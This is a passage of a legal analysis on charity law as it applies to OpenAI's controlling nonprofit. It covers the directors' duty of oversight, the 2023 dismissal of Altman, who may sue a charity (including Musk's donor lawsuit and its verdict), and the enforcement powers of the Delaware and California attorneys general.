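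The founders' pledges could eventually make some charities stockholders. If all seven founders gave away 80% of their Class A stock, they would transfer about 1.3 billion shares, and some might go to charities that care about AI safety. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that can make donations to nonprofits. A charity could meet the ownership threshold for suing with a tiny fraction of these gifts. However, it would have to keep the stock instead of selling it to pay for its work, it could challenge only what the board did after the gift, and it would be suing a company that its donors control.

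## What the directors of a controlling charity must monitor

A charity controls OpenAI's business, so the charity's directors have to supervise a company that other people run. The rules for this supervision come mostly from ordinary corporate law, with an important addition that protects the charity's purpose.

### Whom a charity's directors serve

A charity's directors serve its purpose and the members of the public it is meant to benefit. In counterclaims against its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to outperform humans, benefits all humanity. That description makes everyone a beneficiary, including people who never use OpenAI's products.

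Lawyers often say that a charity's directors owe a duty of obedience to its stated purpose, in addition to the usual duties of care and loyalty. The directors of a nursing charity cannot simply start funding opera, even if they believe opera does more good, whereas the directors of an ordinary ice cream company can switch to selling software if they think it will be profitable.

The main Delaware authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). In 1931 the retailer Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation whose members elected its directors. By 1973 his grandson, also named Fred, was the only member left. The charter required three members, but the younger Fred appointed nobody until 1984, when he secretly chose his spouse and four children. In 1986 the new members voted Fred's three siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the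 case on behalf of the foundation's beneficiaries.

The attorney general also challenged a deal in which the foundation swapped its largest asset, stock in a company that Fred chaired, for American Express shares. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids almost all self-dealing by trustees. The court refused because people who set up a charitable corporation instead of a trust choose the more flexible rules of corporate law, and judges should respect that choice. Judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions any more than a company's.

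The court added that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or puts the assets at risk, violates the charter and exceeds the corporation's legal powers.

Fred still won. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his management, the share swap was fair, and the siblings could not show that the secrecy had harmed the charity or enriched him. Oberly is about control and self-dealing, but two of its smaller rulings bear on oversight.

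Fred went eleven years without appointing members. The court found that this broke the charter and that a timely lawsuit would have forced him to act. But the delay had not threatened the foundation, so it did not raise a question of loyalty. By the same reasoning, a court could order a charity's directors to set up a neglected reporting system, but it would want evidence of danger to the charity before calling them disloyal.

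In the other ruling, the court saw nothing wrong with Fred voting the foundation's stock for himself as a director of several companies, unless this harmed the foundation. Sitting on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group is therefore not in itself a breach of duty, although directors who do so are partly supervising themselves.

### Two boards that failed to supervise

The leading cases on neglect come from outside Delaware. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, patients sued trustees of Sibley Memorial Hospital over its handling of money. The hospital's 1960 by-laws had created finance and investment committees, but neither met until 1971. In the meantime the treasurer, a trustee named Ernst, decided almost alone where to keep the hospital's cash. Ernst left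 large sums in checking accounts, including one that paid no interest, usually held more than $250,000 and once reached nearly $1 million.

The trustees received a yearly audit and ignored the parts about investments. Several testified that Ernst regarded their suggestions as "interference", and none of them insisted.

Judge Gesell held that a charity's directors may delegate such work but must keep supervising the people who do it. Directors can rely on an expert only if they read the expert's reports. If their failure to supervise lets someone else mismanage the charity, they have committed a wrong of their own. He found that all five trustees on trial had breached their duty.

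Gesell imposed a mild remedy, removing nobody and awarding no damages. He required the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and check its accounts against it, trustees to disclose their ties to banks, and every new trustee to read the opinion. He noted that the whole board shared the blame, that the hospital had largely corrected the problem, and that no trustee had profited from the lax supervision.

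The directors of a Pittsburgh nursing home fared worse in the Third Circuit's *In re Lemington Home for the Aged* (2015). The court described a charity whose rate of health and safety deficiencies was about three times the state average. In 2001 an independent review urged the board to replace the home's administrator, Mel Lee Causey. The directors obtained a $178,000 grant to search for a successor but never used it for that purpose. In 2004 two residents died in suspicious circumstances. Causey worked part-time for most of that year on a full salary, although state law required a full-time administrator. The directors also discovered that the chief financial officer had not been keeping proper books, but they left that officer in charge as a kind of chief executive.

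The home went bankrupt in 2005. Its creditors sued on the charity's behalf, and in 2013 a jury found fifteen directors and officers together liable for $2.25 million. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding that the directors had breached their duty of care. They had known about the mismanagement and "stuck their heads in the sand". But the court threw out punitive damages of $350,000 against each of five directors, because there was no evidence that they had acted out of malice or for personal gain.

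### Whether the *Caremark* standard applies

These two failures correspond to the two parts of Delaware's oversight duty. Sibley's trustees had committees on paper but no working system, and Lemington's directors received clear warnings and did nothing. But neither case is a *Caremark* ruling. *Stern* came 22 years before *Caremark*, and in *Lemington* the Third Circuit relied on a Pennsylvania statute that holds nonprofit directors to the care of a person of ordinary prudence. *Oberly* also predates *Caremark*.

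A Delaware judge would probably apply *Caremark* to a charity because *Oberly* adopts corporate standards so broadly. Directors would then be harder to hold liable than in the Pittsburgh case, where ordinary carelessness was enough. An attorney general seeking damages from directors protected by exculpation might have to prove bad faith.

Lemington's directors might have lost even under that test, because they knew about the mismanagement, and Delaware treats directors who knowingly fail in their duties as disloyal even if they don't profit. The trial judge had dismissed the claim that they were disloyal, but the appeals court took this to mean that they had not sought personal profit.

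A charitable purpose could also widen the range of dangers directors must monitor, probably more than a PBC's mission does. A charity exists only for its purpose, so a serious threat to that purpose threatens the corporation itself. Under *Oberly*, an action that clearly threatens the purpose also exceeds the corporation's legal powers. An attorney general could therefore argue that a charity's directors must monitor for model releases that are dangerous but break no statute.

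This argument is speculative because oversight claims normally require a violation of law, and a judge might not accept a charter violation instead. It is also weaker if a subsidiary releases the model, since the subsidiary has its own charter and the charity may have done nothing except fail to stop the release.

### Supervising a business that another board runs

Unlike Sibley's trustees, who had to watch their own treasurer, the OpenAI Foundation's directors have to watch a separate corporation with its own board and managers. If Gesell's rule applies to them, they may let that board run the business as long as they keep checking its performance.

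The directors of a controlling charity probably can't leave everything to others. The US Justice Department cited a 1982 legal opinion which concluded that, under Delaware law, a nonprofit's directors may not delegate core management duties to outsiders. That opinion concerned the nonprofit that ran Radio Free Europe. The Foundation pursues its mission largely through one company. Other people can decide what that company charges, but the Foundation's own directors should judge whether the company still serves the mission and what to do if it doesn't.

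To make that judgment, the directors need information from the company. A standing obligation to report matters more than a right to ask questions, which is useful only to directors who already suspect something. The directors also need people who can interpret the reports and who do not work for the managers under review. The company's own safety staff can be excellent sources, but the company can reassign them. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that at the end of 2024 OpenAI was dissolving that team and disbanding its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI under human control (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

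Even good reports may leave directors unsure whether a model is safe. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto (2026) took this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Directors may therefore have to rely heavily on the candor of the people who run the tests.

Finally, the charity's directors need a way to act on what they learn. Their strongest power is to appoint and remove the people who run the business, and OpenAI's directors used it in 2023.

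### What OpenAI's board knew

Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, its charity's board oversaw the for-profit arm directly. Most of the sworn evidence about that board comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the charity's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk lost because the jury found that he had filed his claims too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of 2023 was right.

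Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. According to Lopatto, Toner was unsurprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, also criticized the launch without notice.

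The charity's purpose was to see that powerful AI benefited humanity, and its directors could hardly judge the public release of a new AI system if they heard about it only afterwards. This does not mean that a board must approve every product, and few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become.

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed risky models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly said the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Musk's lawyer told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

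The evidence for that second claim is thinner. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had reported the episode to other board members in 2023. But in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony supports a complaint that Altman misstated the lawyers' view, but it does not show that the model was released without review.

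Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the charity's structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about what Altman told them. If those doubts were justified, the directors were in a worse position than Sibley's trustees, who could have learned the truth by reading an audit.

### The dismissal and its reversal

By autumn 2023 the board included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

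The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it might leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

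The board dismissed Altman on November 17. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The board's complaint was that it could not do its job of supervising while Altman was in charge. Nobody seems to have testified that it acted to stop a particular dangerous model.

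Over the following days, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed the letter supporting Altman's return, and later explained that he was trying to save the company. Murati, the source of most or all of the screenshots in the memo, also backed Altman's return because OpenAI seemed at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. Within a week Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

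### Altman's and OpenAI's account

Altman rejected the testimony about dishonesty, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman also argued that years of hard work at OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity".

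OpenAI's lawyers attacked the way the directors had reached their decision. Sutskever agreed under questioning that much of the memo was secondhand. It repeated a story Murati had heard from a colleague, that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job, but Sutskever had never asked the colleague about it. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo either, and knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. Asked why, he said that it "didn't occur to me". He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

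The lawyers also suggested that the directors had other motives. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The weekend after the dismissal, the board briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and the other directors were much more open to the idea than Sutskever. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify handing it to a competitor, but a charity's directors could argue that the competitor's leaders would serve the charity's purpose better. To make that argument, they would need to have considered the question for longer than a weekend.

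These points weaken the memo more than they weaken the case against Altman. Murati testified under oath about what Altman had told her directly, and Toner and McCauley described their own experience on the board. Toner and McCauley have a reason to defend the decision over which they lost their seats. But when Sutskever was deposed, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal bills, so he did not obviously gain by criticizing Altman.

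After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but felt too far removed to judge the investigation.

### Which duty failed

If the former directors' account is accurate, Altman's failure was the clearest. A board that delegates to a chief executive depends on honest reports, so an executive who misleads it about a safety review undermines the supervision the law requires of the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a charity's board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts, and no court has found that they did.

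The directors' own oversight record is mixed. Toner was already used to a poorly informed board when ChatGPT came out, a year before the dismissal. If the directors did little in that time to get regular reports or their own advisers, they had something in common with the trustees who let Ernst brush them off. But Sibley's committees did not meet for more than a decade, while OpenAI's independent directors asked for evidence and removed the chief executive. A Delaware court would be unlikely to find bad faith in directors who acted so forcefully on the warnings they had.

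The directors' care in making the decision is easier to criticize. In hindsight, Sutskever called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". A few interviews could have made the case much stronger, although each would have increased the risk of Altman finding out. Still, the directors had a long memo, the accounts of two senior executives and their own dealings with Altman, which is probably enough to avoid a finding of gross negligence. They prepared much less well for the aftermath. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

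The hardest question is whether the duty to the charity's purpose can allow directors to let the company be destroyed. When the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled, that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. Such a remark would be close to an admission of disloyalty at an ordinary company, but it can be correct at a charity, because the directors serve humanity's interest in safe AI and OpenAI is only a means to that end. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think these were among them.

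Toner could cite *Oberly* for the duty to advance the charity's goals, and the executives could cite it for the duty to protect its assets. The court did not explain what directors should do when these duties conflict, and a judge would probably have accepted either choice if the directors had made it honestly. That deference would protect both the decision to dismiss Altman and the decision to bring him back.

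### Legal power and usable power

OpenAI's board had the votes to dismiss its chief executive and did so without needing a court to confirm its power. But it had no way to keep the business running afterwards, because the employees could leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The power to remove an executive is of limited use if the people who would have to carry on the work refuse to accept the decision.

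Lemington's directors, by contrast, had the authority to replace their administrator, a report recommending it and a grant to pay for the search. There is no sign that the staff would have walked out. Because the directors could have replaced the administrator and didn't, a jury could reasonably blame them for the result.

OpenAI's board might have kept more of its power if it had taken smaller steps earlier. It could have required advance notice of every major release, hired its own technical adviser and asked for the safety board's conclusions in writing. Employees are less likely to revolt over a request for a report than over the loss of their chief executive, and a refusal would have given the directors firsthand evidence. The OpenAI Foundation's current Safety and Security Committee has this kind of intermediate power because it can halt a release without dismissing anyone.

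Fried and Reiter treat 2023 as a case of guardians doing too much. It also shows how little a charity's board can do with only its most drastic power, dismissing the chief executive. At the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers put the value of the charity's stake in the business at $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that it could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. But a stake that large also makes dismissing a chief executive riskier now than it was in 2023. If employees threatened to leave in response, the directors would be risking most of the charity's wealth, which *Oberly* requires them to protect.

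## Who can sue when a charity has no stockholders

No court reviewed the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, or the decision to bring him back. A judge can review what a charity's directors do only if someone with standing sues, and few people have standing.

A charity has no stockholders to bring a derivative suit. It may have members, who often elect its directors, but many charities have none, and at others the directors are the only members. The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue either. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, explained that they are ordinarily too indefinite a group to enforce the charity's purpose. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, who would disagree about much of what the company does. The law therefore gives the attorney general the main responsibility for enforcement and lets a short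 list of private parties help.

### Which state's list applies

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation that works mainly in California. OpenAI argued that California's list of who can sue a charity did not apply to it because Delaware law governs its internal affairs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in federal court in Oakland, rejected that argument on January 15, 2026. She noted that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and allegedly misused them there (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), but a Delaware judge might disagree with her.

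Delaware seems to allow fewer kinds of plaintiffs. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift names only directors and the attorney general as typical plaintiffs, not donors or relators. Under Delaware's corporation law, "stockholder" generally means "member" when a corporation has no stock, so a member should also be able to bring a derivative suit.

California has separate rules for separate wrongs. A breach of charitable trust means using a charity's assets for something other than the purpose for which it received them, and FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* gives the list of people who may sue over one. Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, sets out the rules for self-dealing and for removing a director. (California calls this kind of charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which has nothing to do with a PBC.)

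| Private plaintiff | Breach of charitable trust (section 5142) | Self-dealing by directors (section 5233) | Removing a director (section 5223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Officer** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Member** | Yes, on the charity's behalf | Yes, on the charity's behalf | Only together with enough other members |
| **Relator** | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| **Person with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets** | Yes | No | No |

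A reversionary interest is a right to get the assets back if the charity misuses them.

Section 5142 also limits what a successful plaintiff can obtain. A judge may cancel a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit, and may not cancel it if any of them paid in good faith without actually knowing of the restriction on the charity's assets. A plaintiff who wanted to undo an investor's deal with OpenAI would therefore have to sue the investor too, and the case might depend on what the investor knew.

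### Fellow directors

Directors have the clearest right to sue. In *Holt*, 3 of the 26 trustees of a Los Angeles college of osteopathy sued the other 23, accusing them of turning it into a conventional medical school. California's attorney general had reviewed the changes, decided they would not harm the public interest, and refused to let the three sue as relators.

The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue. Traynor reasoned that a charity has few trustees, and that they are responsible for running it and are the people most likely to discover wrongdoing. He added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if some other use would also benefit the public.

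A director who sues the rest of the board is likely to lose their seat. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, named after the philanthropist who had been her partner for over 16 years. After his death, the other four directors supported settling a claim by his disinherited son. The settlement eventually cost $15 million including taxes. Turner opposed it and sued the other directors in May 2017. At the board's election that November, the four nominated one another and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts held that she could not continue the case because she was no longer a director.

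The California Supreme Court reversed those rulings in August 2023. Under California's statutes, the plaintiff has to be a director only on the day the case begins. Guerrero wrote that otherwise, directors accused of misconduct could end a lawsuit by getting rid of the person who brought it.

Three months later, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley agreed to leave OpenAI's board. If the California statutes applied, they could have sued over Altman's conduct before leaving and continued the case afterwards, but they could not have started one as former directors. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its Restatement on charities would go further and let former directors sue if they lost their seats for trying to deal with the harm to the charity. Toner and McCauley's account of 2023 comes close to that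 description.

Delaware courts have also heard suits by ousted directors. The Kirby siblings sued after their brother's new members voted them off the family foundation's board, although they were challenging that removal, among other things.

### Members

Much like a stockholder, a member who sues on behalf of a California charity must have belonged to it at the time of the events in dispute, and must either have asked the board to act or explain why they didn't ask.

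Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former members of OpenAI, tried to use this route to challenge alleged self-dealing by its directors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim in March 2025 because Musk had left in 2018 and Zilis in 2023, and past membership was not enough to sue (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

Membership adds little protection where the directors are the only members, as they were at the Prebys Foundation, because a director who loses a board seat also stops being a member.

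### Relators

Almost anyone can ask to become a relator, a private person who sues in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. In California, according to Guerrero, the applicant sends the request to the attorney general and to the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. A successful applicant must promise to pay all the costs of the case and find guarantors for that promise. It is unclear whether relators who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

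The attorney general also keeps control and can rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. A relator supplies money and effort but cannot continue a case the attorney general wants to end.

Musk and Zilis applied for relator status, but the attorney general had not answered when Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025. Without the attorney general's permission, they could not bring the self-dealing claim as relators. Relator status helps when an attorney general agrees with a complaint and lacks the staff to pursue it, but not when the problem is the attorney general's inaction.

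### People with a special interest

Courts sometimes let outsiders sue if they have a much more definite interest in the charity than the general public does. In the 1970s, for example, a court let patients sue Sibley Memorial Hospital's trustees because the patients belonged to an identifiable group that the hospital treated and charged.

A similar group is hard to find for OpenAI. Its users are too numerous, and they have no greater claim on a mission to benefit humanity than people who never use its products. Hugging Face's grievance about the July 2026 attack concerns its own business, not the charity. A research group with a written promise of a grant from the OpenAI Foundation would have a contractual interest, though probably only in the grant.

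### Donors

Under the traditional rule, donors lost any right to sue when they gave their money. The 1959 Restatement of Trusts said that the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, could not enforce it. The 2012 version added settlors to the list of permitted plaintiffs.

California courts had already moved toward letting donors sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on conditions that included support for basic research. If UCLA failed to meet them, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor alleged that UCLA had not hired a qualified person. The court held that the attorney general's power to sue did not prevent the donor from suing.

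Musk's gifts were much less straightforward than that one. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that disputes over donor intent usually involve a written gift agreement, and that donors often lack standing even then. The organization, which represents donors' interests, has promoted a model bill in several states to change this.

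### What Musk gave and what he was told

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, according to the January 2026 ruling, though the court's 2025 order put the figure above $44 million. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and paid $12.7 million towards the rent. The founders had agreed that OpenAI would be a nonprofit, try to make its technology open source (free for others to use and modify), and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". But no document set out the terms of Musk's gifts.

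By 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them to start a company on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent similar assurances. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it was a lie" if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later.

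Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent. In August 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the terms for a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk did not reply. OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019 and then moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He sued in August 2024, about a year and a half after Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

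### The rulings before trial

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. She wrote that the emails were suggestive but that whether they had created a charitable trust was a "toss-up", and an injunction requires a stronger case. Legal experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) also thought the question was open. Gonzalez Rogers still accepted that Musk had standing as a settlor and offered an early trial, because using the public's money to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause serious harm.

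OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers in October 2025 to decide the main claims in its favor without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued in part that Musk had given up any interest in his donations because he made them through an intermediary nonprofit and through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money and only take the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in the January 2026 ruling. She reasoned that Musk had advised the managers to send the money to OpenAI and they had done so, and that a contrary rule would leave many charitable gifts unenforceable.

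OpenAI also argued that the gifts had no specific purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" does. Musk said he had attached two terms, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. The evidence was mixed, so the judge left the question for trial.

The judge also let Musk's unjust enrichment claim proceed, which alleged that OpenAI and its leaders had kept his money after breaking an implied agreement about its use. Another claim accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. She cited a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

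### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different result. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said she had always stated that she would accept the jury's verdict. The Decoder (2026) reports that she also found substantial evidence to support it.

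According to The American Bazaar, the deadlines for the three remaining counts were August 5, 2021, for breach of charitable trust, August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment, and November 14, 2021, for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added in November 2024. These dates fit a two-year limit for unjust enrichment and a three-year limit for the other two counts. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI could point to the unanswered draft from 2018, Musk's remark about Microsoft in 2020, and his own testimony that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled".

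The verdict form asked the jurors about the deadlines first, and they never reached the allegations themselves. The case therefore left these questions undecided:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust;
- if so, whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman breached it;
- whether any of them was unjustly enriched;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo correctly told the Daily Journal that "there's no finding on breach of charitable trust." There was also no finding on OpenAI's defense, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* summarizes as the claim that the donations were too unspecific to create a trust.

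Gonzalez Rogers did decide donor standing, twice ruling in Musk's favor. But she is a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so her rulings do not bind California's courts, let alone Delaware's.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Press reports from that week describe only a plan to appeal. Winning would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk learned of the changes is largely a question of fact. If he did get the verdict reversed, OpenAI could ask the same court to reject donor standing. Musk's AI company, xAI, has a separate appeal before the Ninth Circuit in a lawsuit over trade secrets, as reported in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

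### A competitor as plaintiff

The reasons for limiting who can sue resemble those for the ownership threshold. People with a grudge or a competing business could use lawsuits to harass a charity and drain money from its work. Letting more people sue could also force the charity to defend the same decision twice, once before the attorney general and once against a private plaintiff.

Musk's case gives all these worries some support. He runs xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI that he started in March 2023. xAI joined the lawsuit as a plaintiff, and the injunction it and Musk requested would have restricted OpenAI's dealings with investors as well as its conversion. In February 2025, while the request was pending, Musk and a group of other buyers offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. That offer is hard to reconcile with the argument that the assets had to stay in a nonprofit, and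 Gonzalez Rogers said that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm. xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, but a different judge dismissed that suit on June 15, 2026 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes an OpenAI statement that called Musk's charity case part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment".

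OpenAI faced a real risk of double litigation. Seven months after the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed its restructuring, a jury was hearing a claim by Elon Musk, a donor, that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit. A victory for Musk could have led to orders that conflicted with the terms the two states had negotiated. Section 5142 reduces this risk by requiring notice to the attorney general, who may join the case, but it doesn't make the private plaintiff wait.

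The opposite danger is that nobody will challenge a breach. Traynor thought that attorneys general might never hear of wrongdoing, or might be too busy to act unless the public harm was serious. Private plaintiffs have little reason to sue in their place because, as in a derivative suit, they would not keep the money they recovered. Few donors would pay for years of litigation against one of the world's most valuable companies. Musk could afford it, and his rivalry with OpenAI may have been part of his reason for suing. His lawsuit made public Brockman's notes and the former directors' sworn accounts of how little OpenAI's board was told.

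A claim can be valid even if the plaintiff has a bad motive. Gonzalez Rogers sensibly separated the issues. She expedited the charity claim because it mattered to the public, and postponed most of the claims that mattered mainly to a competitor. She also rejected the request over OpenAI's investors, for which xAI had offered little more than news articles, and noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion. Her approach is better than barring every donor who has a business interest, since the people who understand an AI developer well enough to sue it will often work for another one.

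Still, a competitor represents the public poorly. Musk wanted to enforce the terms he said he had attached to his gifts, and one of them, open source, could conflict with safety, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. His suit did not address whether OpenAI's directors had monitored the dangers of its models, and his standing as a donor might not have allowed him to raise that issue. A rival could also settle in return for a commercial favor, and section 5142 itself does not require the attorney general to approve the terms. The deadline for suing also depended on what Musk knew and when, and because he waited too long, the public got no answer about OpenAI's assets.

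Former directors would often be better plaintiffs than donors. They know what the board was told, they owed their duties to the charity's whole purpose, and there are too few of them to overwhelm it with lawsuits. The Restatement's rule would let them sue after losing their seats for objecting, without letting every past donor sue too. California's statutes require them to sue before they leave, when they may be relying on the rest of the board to fix the problem. If they don't, and no current director sues, the case will usually be left to the attorney general.

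## Attorneys general: powers, remedies and resources

An attorney general acts for the public and can bring nearly any claim against a charity's board. But the office has many other duties, and an elected politician runs it in Delaware and California.

### Where the authority comes from

In the 15th century, England's courts of chancery began to enforce gifts of property for projects that benefited a community, and the attorney general brought the cases on behalf of the Crown. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) explains that American attorneys general inherited this role through the common law, the rules that judges built up case by case. In 1844 the US Supreme Court held that courts could enforce charitable trusts even in a state with no statute on the subject. Starting with New Hampshire in 1943, states also passed laws that require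 charities to register and report and that authorize investigations.

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An earlier attorney general used the same role to join the Kirby siblings' lawsuit in *Oberly v. Kirby*. The role gives the attorney general standing to sue, but a Delaware judge would still judge directors by the lenient corporate standards that *Oberly* adopted.

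California relies on a statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. *Section 12598* (2024) of the California Government Code gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. It lists other laws the attorney general can use for this purpose, including the unfair-competition law behind the November 2026 complaint against OpenAI. It also lets the state recover its legal fees and the cost of auditors and experts from the charity and the individual defendants, in whatever proportions the court finds fair. If the state's lawsuit was frivolous or in bad faith, the court can make the state pay the charity's costs instead.

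The attorney general can take some steps without a judge, such as suspending a charity's registration or, under Section 12591.1 of the California Government Code, issuing a cease-and-desist order. The same section sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for violations intended to deceive or defraud, an amount that would be negligible for a charity as rich as the OpenAI Foundation.

*Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), an article by ten state and federal officials, reports that many states' charity governance laws do not cover charities incorporated elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that California's act does cover them if they do business or hold assets in the state, and gives OpenAI's charity, the Foundation, as an example. Because OpenAI signed the memorandum, it would have trouble arguing later that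 only Delaware may supervise the Foundation, although Delaware law still sets the duties of the Foundation's directors.

### From first letter to court order

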